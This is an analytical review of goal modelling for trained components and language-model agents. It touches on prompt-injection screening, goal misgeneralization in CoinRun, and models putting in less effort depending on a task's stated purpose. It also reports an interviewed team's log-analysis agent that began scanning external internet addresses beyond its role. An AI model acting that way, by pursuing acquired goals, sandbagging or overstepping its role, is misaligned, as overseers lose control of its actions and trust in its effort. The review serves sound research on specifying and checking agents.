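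The 0% and 8% come from different repairs. Fine-tuning changed what the detector could recognize, while cautious braking left the detector unchanged and relied more on the controller, whose rule an engineer can read. Acting on low confidence may make the car brake when nobody is there, which conflicts with the softgoal of a smooth ride. An earlier change to the detector and its thresholds had already caused unnecessary braking, but Bennaceur and colleagues do not report how often the cautious controller does this.

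They attribute the larger detector's late braking to its speed, since it took 7.22 milliseconds to process an image instead of 5.62. That explanation seems doubtful, because a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels only about two centimeters in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Some other delay may have been responsible, or the detector's confidence may have risen too late.

For fine-tuning, the starting figure of 100% refers to scenarios in which the system had previously failed, so it isn't the rate at which the original car would hit children in general. The numbers of runs were also small. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The original fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repaired system had the same number, five successes out of five would be weak evidence, because a system that brakes in time on only 55%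 of runs would get five out of five about once in 20 attempts.

Fine-tuning probably helped, since a change from consistent failure to consistent success is hard to explain by chance. It is unclear how reliable the result is outside the scenarios tested. The detector, YOLOv5, dates from 2020, so its failures are also weak evidence of how well newer detectors recognize children.

Bennaceur and colleagues state that they didn't separate REAL's effect from that of the repairs. Someone who noticed that the car was hitting children could have fine-tuned the detector without a goal model. REAL adds a record of which goal failed, under what condition, and what each repair did about it. No stakeholders took part in the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether they could agree on which failures were acceptable. Repeating the process need not lead to a stable design, because a repair in one place can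 cause a new failure in another.

### A reliable reader in an unfamiliar office

The meeting scheduler shows why engineers can't assume that a rate tested in one setting will hold in another. The earlier calculation multiplied the chances that a participant replies on time (0.90), that the program reads her constraints correctly (0.95) and that she attends (0.98) to get about 0.84.

Suppose the 0.95 comes from testing the trained reader on e-mails from one university department. A hospital then adopts the scheduler. Its staff write "on nights till the 9th" or "post-call Tuesday", and the reader gets only 70% of these messages right. If the other two figures stay the same, the result is:

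0.90 × 0.70 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62

Nobody has changed the program, and the university test was accurate. The engineers mistakenly treated 0.95 as a property of the reader alone, when it also depended on a particular collection of e-mails. Their domain properties should have included the assumption that future messages would resemble those e-mails, but nobody had written it down.

The new figure also changes what the engineers should fix. At the university, the best single improvement was to get more people to reply on time. At the hospital, getting everyone to reply on time would raise the result only to about 0.69, while perfect reading would raise it to about 0.88. An engineer who still used the old figure would spend the budget on reminders instead of on better reading.

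Most workplaces would have both familiar and unfamiliar e-mails. If the reader gets 95% of the familiar ones and 70% of the unfamiliar ones right, the overall result falls below 0.80 once about a sixth of the messages are unfamiliar. A monitor could detect this if participants corrected the program's mistakes. Without corrections, the program's records would look complete, and the initiator would notice only that people were missing meetings.

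A reader with hand-written rules could also fail at the hospital, but its programmer could check the rules and see that none covers "post-call". The trained reader has no list of rules to check, so its engineers need to collect some hospital e-mails and test it on them.

### What the goal model can still establish

Goal ownership applied to trained components with little change. The law-enforcement team used refinement to separate the 15 goals it wanted to give to models from the 15 it didn't, and when a model performed poorly, the team had a reason to reassign its goal. But assigning a goal to a model doesn't make anyone answerable for the model's mistakes, an objection Chopra and Singh had already raised about schedulers. The team dealt with this by requiring an investigator to approve each action.

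The logic of refinement also still works. If the reader's records match the e-mails, and the e-mails match people's plans, then the records match people's plans. This proof doesn't depend on how the reader was built. Obstacles remain useful too, although engineers now find many of them by experiment.

In KAOS, an agent responsible for a goal never does anything the goal forbids. A programmer can argue from the instructions in hand-written code that it meets this requirement, but that argument did not extend to trained components. Testing a trained e-mail reader on 1,000 messages covers only 1,000 of its possible runs, and a single misread message violates the goal. At a 95% success rate, it would misread about 50 of them.

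Engineers therefore have to assign the reader a different goal, such as reading at least 95% of messages correctly, and weaken the parent goal to match. They also have to specify which messages the figure covers, such as "e-mails from this department's staff about a single meeting". That is a domain assumption, which someone can monitor and dispute. Even then, their evidence that the reader meets the goal comes from a sample, and they need a new sample after retraining the reader or when different people start writing to it.

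## Language-model agents in goal models (2023–2026)

A current language model could take over the e-mail reader's job without labeled examples. It could also do most of the meeting scheduler's other work: write to the participants, remind those who don't answer, pick a date and book the room. Engineers building such a system have to decide how much of this work to give the model, and requirements researchers disagree about whether goal models help with that decision.

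### A scheduler with three kinds of agent

Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, in *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems*, begin with the simplest design, in which a language model does the whole job by itself: making a plan, contacting people and settling on a date. They accept that current models can perhaps do this, but object that nobody could be sure why the model treated one participant differently from another, and that it might ignore someone important.

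They divide the work among four actors instead. Here, a symbolic agent is a program that follows explicit rules, and a neural agent is one that uses a language model.

| Actor | Kind | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting initiator | Human | Sets the possible times, the place and the list of participants |
| Meeting organizer | Symbolic | Decides how to collect people's constraints and delegates the rest |
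| Communication agent | Neural | Writes to participants and extracts their constraints from the replies |
| Scheduling agent | Symbolic | Finds the best time, for example with a constraint solver |

Their notation, i+, extends iStar 2.0 with details that a program needs, such as each task's precondition, trigger and effect. It also has rules for translating each diagram into a program. These rules define what the diagram means, which iStar 2.0 describes only in ordinary prose.

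The central design choice is how much of each agent to model. The diagram refines the organizer's goals down to single tasks. The organizer can collect constraints by e-mail or through Doodle, an online poll, and engineers can see every step of both routes. For the neural agent, the engineers specify only an interface, which states what must be true before the agent starts and the form in which it must return its answer. They don't model how the language model produces that answer.

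### Translating one goal

The target language, IndiGolog, is for programs that sense, plan and act as they run. Each goal in the diagram becomes a procedure for pursuing it and a fluent (a condition that can change over time) that records whether the goal is satisfied. Each task becomes a basic action and a fluent that records whether the agent has performed it. In the scheduler, an AND-refinement becomes a sequence of steps, and an OR-refinement becomes a choice that the program makes when it runs.

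The organizer's goal "constraints collected by e-mail" becomes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. While some participant's constraints are missing, pick one such participant.
2. Delegate the goal of collecting that person's constraints to the communication agent.
3. When nobody is left to pick, wait until everyone has responded.

The communication agent sends the invitation, waits for a reply and passes the text to the language model. Ordinary code handles these steps, so the language model only reads the reply. It must return three lists of times: those when the person is available, those the person prefers, and those the person could accept if necessary. A rule then sets "available" to true for every time in the first list.

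The program treats both the language model's answer and a participant's reply as exogenous actions, meaning events that come from outside the program. KAOS would call the language model's goal a requirement, but the rest of the program can only wait for the model's answer and use it, much as it does with a participant's reply.

Treating the answer as an outside event makes the rest of the system easier to analyze. The IndiGolog interpreter can search for a run that breaks a safety rule, such as one where the system chooses a time before all the important participants have responded. Engineers control which outside events occur in a simulation, so they can test many replies and many sets of lists without running a language model.

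This analysis doesn't cover whether the language model reads participants' messages correctly. Suppose a participant writes "any day except Thursday" and the model puts Thursday in the list of available times. The list has the right form, so the program records that she is free on Thursday, and the scheduling agent may pick that day without breaking any rule. A BDI program has the same problem when its stored beliefs are wrong. Banihashemi and colleagues leave open whether language models interpret such messages accurately enough, and whether users should check the result.

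They offer a design and part of its code but no measurements, such as how often a language model read a reply correctly or how the design compares with giving the model the whole job. Their argument for the design is convincing about the order of steps and whether the organizer contacts everybody. The design also has a drawback that they don't discuss. If someone replies, "Could my deputy come instead?", a language model in charge of the meeting could probably handle it, but the organizer can do so only if somebody has written a procedure for deputies.

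### Checks between the language model and its tools

Many agents have much more freedom than this, because the language model decides which tools to use and in what order. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* applies i* to these agents. Its model has five actors, and the operator matters most for the analysis. The user depends on the agent system to get tasks done, while the operator depends on it for security, monitoring, cost control and compliance with rules.

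The operator's concerns affect almost everything the system does. Each call to the language model costs money, can fail if the provider is down, should leave a record, and exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. A single task therefore affects four softgoals. Programmers tend to copy the code for such concerns into every part of a program that needs it. The method looks for tasks that serve a functional goal and also affect a softgoal, then moves the code for each concern into an "aspect", which programmers write once and attach wherever it applies.

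The twelve resulting patterns each link a softgoal in the i* model to an aspect. Eight adapt familiar techniques, and four are new and specific to agents.

| Concern | Familiar patterns | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Check the user's authority; validate inputs | Restrict what tools can reach; screen text for prompt injection |
| Reliability | Stop calling a failing service; limit the rate of calls | None |
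| Observability | Keep logs; time operations; collect statistics | Record each action and the reason for it |
| Cost | Reuse earlier answers | Set a budget for language-model use |

In the pattern for restricting tools, for example, the aspect compares the requested file, command or web domain with a list of permitted ones before a tool runs, and rejects anything else. In KAOS terms, this is an Avoid goal that the engineers have assigned to ordinary code. If every tool call goes through the check and the list is right, the goal holds whatever the language model decides to do. The i* model also marks the agent's capability with a minus sign, because the restriction reduces it.

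The case study is ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework that had 200 files in the latest version examined. It contained three pieces of code for limiting the rate of calls and three for keeping the agent inside its own workspace, so a programmer could fix a security flaw in one and miss the others. Yijun Yu, the paper's author, rebuilt the rate-limiting code for eight functions and replaced about 195 lines with eight one-line annotations. This count excludes the code of the existing library that the annotations call. The figures for how widely each concern is scattered are too high because they come from keyword searches. When Yu checked a sample by hand, only 32% of the files flagged for workspace checks involved them, which reduced the estimate from 68 files to about 22.

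The goal model would be more valuable for finding protections that a system lacks, since nobody can find those by searching the code. The analysis identified two, a screen for prompt injection and a record of actions with reasons. The evidence for the first is unclear, because the same paper reports that ZeroClaw's latest version added defenses against prompt injection. Security specialists had also ranked prompt injection as the main risk for such systems, so an engineer could have thought of screening for it without the goal model. The case study does not measure whether an agent built with the patterns behaves more safely.

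### The case for the old vocabulary

Eric Yu, who created i*, thinks it suits AI rather well. In *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI*, he points out that modelers have always viewed an i* actor from outside and attributed goals to it regardless of its internal makeup. They can therefore postpone deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. He argues that a goal dependency, which leaves the method to the dependee, describes well how people rely on a system that can do what they expect without a detailed specification of every step.

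Yu's notation can also represent failure. In i*, a role defines what others expect, and an agent is the particular person or machine that plays the role. Yu expects AI agents, which work on probabilistic principles, to sometimes fall short of their roles, as people do. An analyst could draw the role and the agent in one diagram and mark the shortfall as an unsatisfied dependency. For example, if the language model misreads hospital shift patterns, it plays the role of communication agent badly, and the engineers can consider a different candidate for the role without redrawing everyone else's goals.

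Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Jackson and Zave. Their argument doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, so Park applies it to a language model treated as a black box. The main change is that engineers can't finish the specification in advance. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is too vague to act on, so the system adds company policy and other relevant facts just before the agent acts. Afterward, it checks the result in the world as well as the agent's report. A booking service may accept a request without issuing a ticket, so the system looks for the confirmation e-mail and asks the traveler to approve the final itinerary. Park works through this case and a second, the supervision of industrial equipment, as a conceptual demonstration.

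Some people in the i* community are uncomfortable with modeling people and AI systems alike. *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a panel at that year's i* workshop, where Eric Yu was one of three speakers. One argument in the discussion was that people readily credit AI systems with more intention and reasoning than they have, much as people see faces in clouds and electrical sockets (pareidolia), and that it may be better to model these systems as tools. The panel didn't settle the question. The doubts about reasoning ability carry less weight now than they did in 2024, but the warning about intention doesn't depend on ability, because a very capable system could still lack the goal that a diagram gives it.

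### Are language models too inconsistent for goal models?

The bluntest rejection comes from Yu and Zhao (2026), two researchers at Tencent. Their paper, *4D-ARE*, describes an agent designed to help bank managers review their staff's results. When a manager asked why a region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent recited figures without explaining the shortfall. Yu and Zhao concluded that nobody had specified what it should reason about. They credit KAOS, i* and Tropos with some useful ideas but consider them unsuitable for such an agent because the methods assume that agents behave consistently, treat obstacles as exceptions when a language model needs explicit prohibitions, and produce specifications for code when it needs a prompt.

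Earlier work on goal models already addresses the complaint about consistency. A KAOS agent can be a person, and people are inconsistent, as the ambulance crews were when they pressed their buttons in the wrong order. Letier and van Lamsweerde, and later Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, developed ways to estimate how often a goal will hold when parts of a system sometimes fail. These calculations can include a language model that reads 95% of replies correctly as easily as a participant who answers on time 90% of the time.

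Part of the complaint still holds, because the work on probabilities doesn't establish when engineers may make an agent responsible for a goal that it will meet only 95% of the time. The law-enforcement project of Alrajeh and colleagues exposed the same gap. The calculations also need a fixed set of subgoals, but an agent that chooses its own steps may skip a subgoal in the model and still reach the parent goal. Engineers can run such an agent many times and count its successes, but they can't calculate its success rate from the subgoals.

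The complaint about prohibitions is wrong about KAOS, which has Avoid goals and required preconditions. It is a fairer criticism of i*, which has no equivalent of Avoid. Yu and Zhao also present their own prohibitions as a replacement for obstacles, although prohibitions and obstacles are different things. Their rule that the agent must never make recommendations about anyone's employment, promotion or pay is an Avoid goal. An obstacle to it would be a situation likely to make the agent break the rule, such as a manager asking who deserves a bonus.

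The complaint about prompts is the strongest of the three. A programmer can check code against the permissions and obligations in a KAOS model. If engineers put the same rules in a prompt, the language model may or may not follow them, and there is no code to inspect to find out. Engineers can enforce a rule in the surrounding code only if that code can recognize a violation. A program can easily check whether a file is on a permitted list. Checking whether a paragraph hints that someone should lose his job requires interpreting the text, so it needs a person or another language model, which will make mistakes of its own.

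The results reported for *4D-ARE* illustrate the problem. Analysts interview experts and record the questions the agent should answer, the causes it should consider, its data sources, its rules for giving advice and its prohibitions. They then turn these into a prompt, which was about 200 lines long for the bank. On 20 test questions, the average number of forbidden statements per answer fell from 2.1 to 0.1. That still means about two forbidden statements across the 20 answers, even though some of the rules contain the word "never".

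The comparison agent had only a general instruction to help managers understand performance. The test therefore shows that a language model does better when given the rules, but not that this method finds those rules better than KAOS would have. Yu and Zhao, who describe the results as preliminary, wrote the questions themselves, and one person did the counting.

### Permission to act

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that i* and KAOS lack constructs for levels of permission, approvals, handovers, memory and whether an action can be undone. Developers make these decisions but bury them in prompts, tool descriptions and run-time settings.

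As a remedy, they propose a written policy that sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers. In their example, an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge may read charts and compare lists of medicines by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order. The policy also states when the agent must stop trying and which clinician takes over. Before writing the policy, the team has to justify using an agent at all. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails that test because the steps are mostly predictable and a single prompted model would do.

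KAOS can express more of this than Arora and colleagues suggest. A clinician's approval can be a required precondition for sending instructions, and the ban on signing is an Avoid goal. Deleting a patient's details when the episode of care ends is an Achieve goal with a deadline. But an engineer would have to think of each rule and write it separately, and the goal diagram wouldn't show at a glance what the agent may do unsupervised. The tiers are useful mainly because they require someone to ask, for every action, whether the agent needs supervision. Two experienced practitioners helped shape the proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a real project.

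*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) uses a KAOS model to decide when control should pass back to a person. In one example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. It keeps a score that rises as it sends more reminders and as the resident answers more slowly, refuses or gives up. Above one threshold the agent backs off, and above a higher one a human caregiver replaces it. Replacing the agent is one of van Lamsweerde and Letier's ways to resolve an obstacle. The paper adds a numerical rule for when to do it, which engineers fix before deployment so that the decision isn't left to the language model.

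The score is weak because it mostly measures how the resident reacts. If the agent recommends the wrong dose and she takes it promptly, the score stays low. Almohammadi and colleagues tested the rule mainly in simulations, but they also applied it to recorded runs in which seven language models had faced harmful requests. It raised the refusal rate of two models that already refused most such requests (in one case from 84.1% to 90.9%) and made no difference to the other five. The researchers conclude that such a rule can add to a model's own safety training but can't replace it.

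### Requirements that come from watching the agent

All of these proposals come from researchers or from a single company. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary practice in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewing 36 people who build language-model agents. The typical project they describe is iterative. A team starts with a vague need, decides which parts of it call for an agent, builds a version, watches what the agent does, and then revises its requirements.

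Teams discover some requirements only when the agent does something nobody had thought to forbid. One interviewee built a log-analysis agent and told it to act as an analyst. It took the role too literally and began writing scripts to scan external internet addresses. Another team reviewed its agent's failures, added a requirement that the agent shouldn't be confident without grounds, and delayed the release. These teams found obstacles by experiment, as Bennaceur and colleagues did with their braking system, but they had no goal model to attach the obstacles to. One interviewee said that requirements are "better defined as failure modes".

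Teams also judge whether to accept an agent by its behavior. They run it repeatedly on a set of test cases, including awkward ones agreed with the client, and aim for a success rate the client will tolerate, but the client makes the final decision. According to one interviewee, a language model often generates the test cases. This saves work, but the tests may omit the same situations that the agent fails to handle, much as one faulty sensor could disable both the mine pump and its alarm.

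Asking people about requirements beforehand can still be useful. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a project on a chatbot for a company's personnel department. Researchers interviewed six employees about what would make them trust the chatbot, then linked the resulting requirements to design decisions before testing a prototype. In the interview study, too, one participant on a small, clearly defined project wrote a simple specification at the start that proved nearly right.

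### Prompts as requirements documents

Much of what a team decides ends up in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the language model. Cannavale and colleagues report that the prompt often serves as the main requirements document, with no separate specification. One interviewee called writing it a requirements decision, while another called it a technical tweak.

Both can be right about different lines of the same prompt. Suppose the communication agent's prompt contains these four instructions:

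| Line in the prompt | What it is | Who should be able to change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Most staff finish work at five." | A domain property | Anyone who knows that the hours have changed |
| "Never list a time that the sender has ruled out." | An Avoid goal | The initiator and the participants |
| "Return three lists of times." | Part of the interface | The programmers of the meeting organizer |
| "Quote the relevant words before you answer." | A technique | The developer |

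Jackson and Zave wanted engineers to keep statements of fact apart from statements of what somebody wants. A prompt mixes the two and adds advice on how to do the job. A developer might change "never list" to "avoid listing" because the agent then scores better on the tests. If she treats this as a technical adjustment, she weakens a requirement without asking the people who wanted it. The interview study recommends that teams keep old versions of their prompts, review them with stakeholders and record which requirement each part serves. A goal model is one way to keep that record, since it links each instruction to a goal and to whoever holds it.

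Using the prompt as the only specification carries a further risk. If the agent schedules a meeting badly, the team can't tell whether the instructions were wrong or the language model failed to follow them unless it has an independent statement of what the agent should have done. The test cases can provide that statement for the situations they cover.

### What 36 interviews can show

Cannavale and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, referrals and a public LinkedIn post. Of the 36 interviewees, 22 worked in Europe, 8 in Canada and 6 in the United States. Most were developers, and 19 worked at companies that build software for outside clients. The interviews are good evidence that the practices exist and of how people explain them, but they can't show how common the practices are among everyone who builds agents.

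The counts within the study need the same caution. Of the 36 participants, 23 contributed to the findings about prompts, but the interviews were loosely structured, so the other 13 may have talked about something else. The researchers relied on what participants told them and didn't examine any prompts or test sets. The claim that a prompt often replaces a separate specification came up in a follow-up round of comments with only six participants. The researchers expect their account to fit less well in heavily regulated or safety-critical work, where teams have to specify more in advance.

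None of the interviewees quoted in the paper mentions KAOS, i* or Tropos. The researchers themselves set KAOS and Tropos aside, arguing that these methods assume a rational agent whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand. That accurately describes a BDI program, but not the ambulance crews and meeting participants in KAOS models. The interviewers followed the usual stages of requirements work and encouraged people to use their own words, so someone who sketches goals on a whiteboard might never have called it goal modeling. Judging by the earlier surveys, few of these teams are likely to use a formal goal-oriented method, but the interviews don't settle the question.

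## Whether goal models can describe goals nobody assigned (2018–2026)

An assigned goal specifies what a component should do. Saying that a trained component has acquired a goal is a claim about what it actually does, so evidence can refute it. Teams that watch their language-model agents and revise the requirements already collect such evidence, but KAOS, i* and Tropos have no obvious place to record what the teams infer from it.

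### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behavior so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

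The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for something other than the rewarded goal.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because the agent picks up many by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think that learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They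 were promoting their own proprietary training method, so they had a reason to stress the standard agent's failure, but that motive doesn't easily account for how close its score was to the simple program's. They scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined.

"Go to the end of the level" could still mean several things. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish two of them by making the end wall permeable.

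| Suspected goal | What the agent should do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Head for the coin wherever it is | Generally ignored it |
| Reach the end wall | Stop at the wall, or come back after passing through | Kept going all 114 times |
| Move right | Continue through the wall | Kept going all 114 times |

The network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An engineer writing down "the agent's goal" would therefore find one candidate in the critic and another in the part that chooses the moves. The latter seems the better guide, since it determines what happens in the game.

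In another of their games, Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. In KAOS terms, having a key is a milestone on the way to an open chest, and this agent had learned to pursue the milestone for its own sake.

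More varied training largely fixed the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The assigned goal in all of these experiments was to get the coin, but the goal the agent acquired changed with the training levels.

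### Agent or device?

Several researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a formal test. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of description. A device description lists how a system reacts to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step toward it. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate which kind better explains the system's behavior.

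Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four colored balloons. The device descriptions covered every rule that picks the next move from the previous move and the type of square ahead. The agent descriptions covered four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as likely under the device descriptions. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also fit the device descriptions better, though an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls. They place the thermostat on the borderline between device and agent, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

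Langosco and colleagues built this test into their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires a low reward and behavior that an agent description explains better than a device description. On a grid, the test assigned a probability above 0.999 of coming from an agent to paths toward the wrong place, and 0.07 to paths that imitated a player who had memorized one route. But the researchers generated all these paths by rule to resemble the behavior they had in mind, so the test hasn't yet identified the goal of a trained network. They also acknowledge that the calculation becomes infeasible in large environments.

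Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass as an agent whose goal is to stop the water. They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same if the pipe got wider. Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice that steps left or right and slips the opposite way one time in four. Cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time and stepping left 30%. If the mouse came to slip three times in four, these figures would be reversed, and a mouse that had learned about the change would step left.

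By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would go on switching on the device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished network, which no longer learns, generally isn't. On this view, the CoinRun training process pursued the coin, and the player it produced only moves right. By Langosco and colleagues' test, the player itself could count as an agent with the wrong goal. Language-model agents are harder to classify because one may well change its plan without retraining if someone tells it that a tool now deletes files instead of copying them.

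### A score for the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, the score is:

E[ln P(choice)] − ln(1/n)

P(choice) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system chose, ln is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over many choices. The prediction has one adjustable setting, for how reliably the system pursues the goal, which is set to the value that predicts best. The prediction is otherwise as random as possible.

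Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction is then "toward the cheese, with probability 0.8", which gives:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, since the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's movements just as well. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

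The same calculation works for a simplified CoinRun player who stands in the middle of a corridor and always goes right.

| Suspected goal | Coin always on the right, as in training | Coin equally often on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.69 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

No amount of data from the training levels could distinguish these two goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the measurement conditions and the choice of variables. Anything that behaves predictably gets the highest score for the "goal" of doing what it does, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. Computing the score also requires trying other behaviors in the same environment, which is easy on a grid but may be impossible in a hospital.

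### Language models that do less than they could

If a language model does a task badly, it may be unable to do better, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They test a model on each part of a task, then estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. The model scores 1 if it matches this estimate and 0 if it does no better than chance.

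In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of the blocks were inexact, but it could repeat them any number of times. Most of the eight models estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task and much worse when it was part of a larger one, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The newest models tested are from early 2025, so the results show that such gaps can exist but are poor evidence about current models.

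Engineers could use the same scale to compare two versions of a task that differ only in their stated purpose. Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions say they are for one project, and 60% when the instructions say they are for another. If 80% is a minimum estimate of what the model could have done on either version, and random output would complete none of the tasks, its score for the second version is at most 60/80, or 0.75.

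The assigned goal in both cases is to complete the tasks. The gap would be evidence that the model didn't pursue this goal equally in both, but it wouldn't establish which goal, if any, the model was pursuing instead. On this evidence alone, an engineer couldn't justify adding "avoid the second project" to a goal model of the system.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to these agents. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

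This resembles Keys and Chests, but it is weak evidence that the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys. About 97% of its moves were optimal, so the 75% is a share of very few moves, and the prompt explained what keys were for.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and its target were. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such evidence could help distinguish a component that has the wrong goal from one that has the right goal but is mistaken about where it is, since both may make the same wrong move. Someone still has to infer the goal from how the model uses the map.

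### How far behavior can settle the question

Even a perfect agent with a known goal can be unpredictable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that always choose what they expect to work best and that know exactly how their choices turn out in familiar conditions. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which I will label A and B, and its doctors consider using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different accounts of the disease fit everything the system has ever observed:

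| Account of the disease | Success of A in the new patients | Success of B in the new patients |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B if it has learned the first account and A if it has learned the second, and its record is the same either way. Bellot and colleagues also give a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one choice. This tends to be easier when the new situation was common in the data. Useful predictions are therefore possible, but they are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where engineers most need them.

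Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well some formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that a goal can always be stated more specifically. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese.

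This objection matters less in engineering than in philosophy, because an engineer needs to separate two goals only if they lead to different designs. Whether the CoinRun player is heading for the wall or just moving right matters only if something dangerous is beyond the wall. But the objection means that a description of a component's goal is incomplete unless it includes the conditions in which somebody tested the component.

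### Explaining an action by its goal

Goal models can also generate explanations for users. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models* (2024), Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues describe a meeting scheduler that answers questions about what it did. Suppose its log records that the organizer took a participant's free dates from the participant's calendar, and the goal model links this task to the goal of having the participant's timetable. If the participant asks why, the scheduler answers that the organizer wanted the timetable. Other rules explain a task by a later step it made possible, or by the lack of an alternative, as when a secretary telephoned a participant who keeps no online calendar.

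These rules use the log and the goal model, but no information about what caused the action. Liaskos and colleagues say that engineers can use the rules as they stand only if the system fully complies with the model and logs every task. Even then, some answers are merely "plausible". For example, if both the calendar and the telephone were possible, the scheduler may answer that only the calendar suited the organizer's preference for quick scheduling, even though an optimization procedure outside the model made the choice. Liaskos and colleagues leave learning systems to future work.

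The CoinRun player shows why learning is a problem here. Suppose a goal model lists moving right as a means of getting the coin. For every logged move to the right, the rules would then produce the explanation that the player wanted the coin, both in the training levels, where it looks correct, and just after the player had run past a coin.

An explanation of this kind is faithful if the goal helped produce the action. Engineers can test this by changing the goal, or the facts it depends on, and seeing whether the action changes. In a BDI program, they can delete the stored goal. A trained network has no such entry to delete, but they can move the coin or change only the stated purpose of a task.

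### Three ways to model a trained component

Engineers who have to put a trained component into a goal model have at least three options.

| Option | What they would write about the CoinRun player | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and thresholds | It receives the screen image and returns a move. It must get the coin in 95% of levels. | Existing practice |
| Suspected goal as an obstacle | It moves right wherever the coin is. | Possible extension of obstacle analysis |
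| Actor with inferred goals | It is an actor whose goal is to move right. | Existing practice for attackers; possible extension for trained components |

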